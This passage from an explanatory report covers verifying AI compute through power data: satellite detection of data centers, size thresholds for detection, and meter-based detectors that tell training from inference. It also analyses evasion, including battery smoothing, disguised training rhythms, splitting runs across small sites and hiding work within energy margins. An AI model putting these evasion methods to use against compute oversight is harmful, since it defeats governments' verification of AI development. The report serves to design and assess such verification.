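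Power rules are more useful when combined with chip controls, because power rules can apply to hardware that has already left the factory. A government could, for example, approve grid connections above 50 MW only for owners that register their AI chips and admit inspectors. The same condition would have to apply to air permits for on-site turbines, or developers could avoid it by staying off the grid. Chip rules could keep new chips from going to unregistered sites, and export controls could prevent a company from moving its project to a country without inspections.

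Inspectors would decide which work is allowed, since this can't be determined from a chip registry or an electricity meter. If a site refused inspection, the government could hold back new chips and then order the installed ones switched off. This would work only where the government controls the site's generators as well as its grid connection and is willing to accept the consequences of shutting the site down.

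## Can electricity use reveal an AI facility and what it is doing?

A government has to know that a data center exists before it can inspect the site or order it switched off. Large sites are hard to overlook because they draw a lot of power day and night and have to release nearly all of it outdoors as heat. These signs get weaker as sites get smaller, and they reveal little about what the chips are doing, though meters inside a known site can reveal more.

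### Estimating a site's power from satellite images

Epoch AI finds AI data centers through news reports, company announcements and permits, then studies them in satellite images. Three features together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with large fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Air-quality permits often list the number and size of the generators. Drones with thermal cameras help show when a site has started running.

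The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI works out the capacity of each unit from features such as the number and size of its fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of products:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling units remove heat from power supplies and lights as well as from the computers, and the cooling overhead accounts for this extra heat. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

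At other sites, Epoch AI's model gave results between 77% and 118% of reference values, such as estimates based on the number of chips. Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Misidentifying equipment can also make an estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 GW for one building.

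As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably unlisted rather than hidden, because the catalogue concentrates on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it misses many sites below 100 MW. Some standard Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside.

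Chip sales offer another way to check for hidden AI facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips sold. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. This would limit the size of a hidden cluster only very loosely, since a million H100s would need about 1.3 GW of IT power, more than any AI site now in operation.

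### How small can a site be and still stand out?

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection gets harder as sites shrink. They assumed roughly 1 kW per H100-equivalent, which gives the power draws in the table.

| H100-equivalents | Draw | Typical cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of chillers or cooling towers | The biggest cryptocurrency mines, which draw up to 500 MW |
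| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers, plus smelters, paper mills and large campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, plus a very large number of commercial buildings |

The data center counts are worldwide estimates from 2023, and the count for 10 MW sites is probably too low. The power draws are rounded down for H100s, which need about 1.3 kW of IT power each, but they are too high for newer chips. With the GB200s at Meta's site, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 7 MW.

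A 10 MW AI site is easier to identify by its cooling equipment than by its electricity use. A utility can easily spot a steady 10 MW load, but the load could belong to a chemical plant or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. An AI site's cooling is more distinctive because the site produces so much heat in a small building, needing only about 2,000 square meters of floor space for 10 MW. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of large towers beside a small building is unusual.

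A 1 MW AI site has chillers that look like those of a hospital or supermarket. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-meter container and uses the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that millions of mid-size commercial customers could hide a 100 kW load. That count must include many whose draw is lower or less steady, because a million buildings drawing 100 kW around the clock would use 100 GW, almost as much as all of US industry. But even 100,000 such buildings would be far too many to inspect.

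The evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW comes from a single small test. Joshua Clymer's satellite image classifier detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this shows detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that it is impossible at smaller sizes. Intelligence agencies may do better. False alarms also matter in a wide search. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads in a search of a million buildings.

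Facilities of every size are less likely to be detected if their operators try to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest of these would be hard to conceal.

Earlier assessments differed on how useful power and heat would be. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) considered infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from computing is hard to hide. They also suggested estimating a site's computation from its energy use, but warned that these rough estimates might reveal only large violations.

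Scher and Thiergart were more skeptical because they considered a government that secretly divides a training run among many sites. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they thought was too little to reveal the site. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 H100s. The two assessments are compatible if the hopeful one applies to sites well above 10 MW and the skeptical one to smaller sites.

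### Better chips make sites harder to find

If hardware becomes 1.4 times as efficient each year, a cluster that needs 10 MW today will need much less in five years for the same computing:

10 MW ÷ 1.4^5 = 1.9 MW

That would take it from a size at which Clymer's program found every site to one at which the program found none. A 100 MW cluster would shrink to 10 MW in just under seven years. Scher and Thiergart assumed faster progress of 1.6 times a year, which would shrink the 10 MW cluster to less than 1 MW in five years.

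With algorithms also improving 2.8-fold a year, the power needed to train a model of a given quality would fall from 100 MW to 10 MW in about 20 months.

The leading companies' sites will remain easy to find because their power draw keeps growing, but smaller sites whose systems can match today's best models will become harder to find.

### How training and inference differ on a meter

Meters can measure a declared site's power draw much more precisely than satellite images can. During training, the draw rises and falls regularly, often about once a second, because the GPUs work in step.

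Inference is less regular. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes GPUs that switch rapidly between reading a prompt at high power, writing an answer at lower power, and idling. Earlier measurements cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) also showed separate reading and writing phases. Users send requests at different times, so the servers do not all change phase together.

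The size of the swings in power draw is not enough to tell training from inference. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated inference whose power draw fluctuated more than that of training at frequencies around 1 Hz. The inference fluctuations were spread over many frequencies, while the training fluctuations formed a narrow peak at a single frequency.

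### Readings from single chips

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors built into Nvidia GPUs to record nine measurements every second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. From 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, they built a program that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

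The operator controls these sensors and could falsify the readings, so inspectors could rely on them only if the chips had tamper-proof hardware to protect the data.

An external probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power draw when the GPU updates the model, because that step mostly moves data in memory.

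Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four kinds of disguised training. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. With an extra rule that looks for the dip, their program recognized at least 98% of even the hardest kind to detect.

These results may be harder to repeat at a real site. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but a five-second sample of a large job with longer steps could fail to capture one. Inspectors would also need physical access to the servers, and covering every GPU at Meta's site would take 83,000 probes.

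### Finding training from a site's total power

Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that needs only one electricity meter for the whole site. A slow GPU or a shift in temperature can change the length of a training step, so the detector has to track that length as it varies.

It first divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces. In each piece, it measures how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz stands out. It then chooses one frequency per piece to get the highest possible score:

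score = average strength of the chosen frequencies − penalty for jumps between them

Training scores high because one frequency stays prominent throughout and changes slowly. Inference also has strong frequencies, but they jump around, and the penalty for jumps lowers its score.

In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes while wrongly flagging 1% of inference recordings as training. A simpler test for a fixed frequency worked almost as well when the rhythm of the power draw was steady, but detected only 23% of runs when the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. An ordinary billing meter, which typically records use every 15 to 60 minutes, is far too slow.

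A day has 288 five-minute periods, so testing each one separately with a 1% error rate would cause about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined a whole day's results into one test, which raised a false alarm on three of 2,000 simulated days. The test still detected 87% of training runs within a day against the most effective of the eight ways they tried to disguise the rhythm. In a small training experiment, that disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

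No one has yet tested the method on a real data center. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real power data. Other loads with a regular cycle, including some large batches of inference and the chips' power controls, can also trigger the detector.

The frequency range is another limit because it covers only training steps that last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. Some large jobs pause only every few tens of seconds, and detecting those would take longer recordings.

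Running training and inference at the same site smooths its total power draw but leaves short, steep changes, according to *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026). Mixing the two may not hide a large training run, however, since the simulated detector still found one that accounted for only a fifth of the site's peak AI load.

### Smoothing hides the rhythm

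Batteries that protect the grid from a training run's power swings also hide those swings from a meter on the grid side. In the simulations, smoothing that removed half of the swing barely affected detection. When smoothing removed 90% or more at frequencies near the middle of the range, the detection rate fell to between 45% and 63%. A battery that absorbed the whole swing would leave no swing for the meter to detect.

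Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the battery and the chips. A meter on the battery itself would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If each rack has its own battery, inspectors would need meters inside the racks.

Moving the meter helps less when the chips themselves smooth the power draw, as with Meta's filler computation and the GB200's power floors. Kimpson and colleagues' detector still found every simulated run when filler work raised the draw during pauses. But Meta reported that its own filler eliminated the pulses on a large cluster, so the detector needs testing on real equipment.

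Utilities limit power swings, so companies have an innocent reason to install equipment that smooths their power draw. A flat reading is therefore neither proof that a site is running inference nor evidence of cheating.

### How much hidden computing can a meter rule out?

Estimating computation from energy use, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, works poorly if the operator wants to mislead inspectors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that one operation on an A100 GPU can use from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format matters most, but the values being multiplied can also nearly double the energy.

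Suppose an operator declares 16-bit work that uses 42% of an A100's peak speed, or 131 trillion operations per second. Such work took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, so it could draw anywhere from 144 W to 287 W. The power the chip draws apart from computing is uncertain by another 41 W. If the declared work is as cheap as possible but inspectors must allow for the most expensive case, up to 184 W could go to hidden work:

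184 W ÷ 0.51 picojoules = 361 trillion operations per second

The lowest energy measured for a hidden 8-bit operation is 0.51 picojoules. The result is 1.16 times the A100's entire 16-bit capacity, which is possible because the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

This is a worst case that real programs may not be able to reach. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's 16-bit capacity while using the same total energy as a run with no hidden work.

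Inspectors can tighten the limit on hidden work by rerunning the declared work on a trusted machine. This could lower the limit from 116% of the chip's capacity to 34%, and assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's other power use could lower it to 5.9%. But rerunning the declared work helps little unless inspectors also know the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking that speed is ready for use when the operator may be dishonest.

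Even a 5.9% margin would matter at the largest sites. At a site with a million H100-equivalents, it would amount to 59,000 of them, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks at the useful speed assumed earlier. This assumes that a result from single A100s applies to a whole site of newer chips, which Kimpson and colleagues leave as an open question.

### What needs inspectors or chip records

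| Question | What power data can show alone | What else inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a large site here? | Usually, above about 10 MW | Permits or a visit to confirm that it has AI chips |
| Are its chips switched off? | Yes, if the meters cover every power source | Checks that nobody has moved chips elsewhere |
| Is it training a model? | Often, if the draw has a clear rhythm | Protected chip readings or access to the code |
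| Is it doing more computing than declared? | Only if the excess is very large | Repeat runs of declared work and chip logs |
| Is the model allowed? | Nothing | Code, training records and interviews |
| Are there small undeclared sites? | Very little | Records that follow each chip from the factory |

Power data can also set an upper limit on a site's computing capacity without information from the operator. If the best available hardware provides 1,370 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, as at Meta's site, a site that draws 5 MW cannot run more than about 6,900 H100-equivalents at full speed. The limit has to rise as new chips appear.

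Inspectors could check chip identifiers against the declared inventory and use the chips' activity logs to see whether the operator ran only approved code. Wasil and colleagues point out that governments may find such inspections intrusive. Power readings are easier to accept because they do not expose a company's code or data.

Inspectors could learn more from power readings if they first had a short period of greater access. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting them see the code for some harmless jobs while recording the chips' power use and communication. The inspectors could then train a classifier on correctly labeled examples from that site and ask to see more only when later readings did not match the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought such a system could be ready in less than two years and might work even against a competent adversary.
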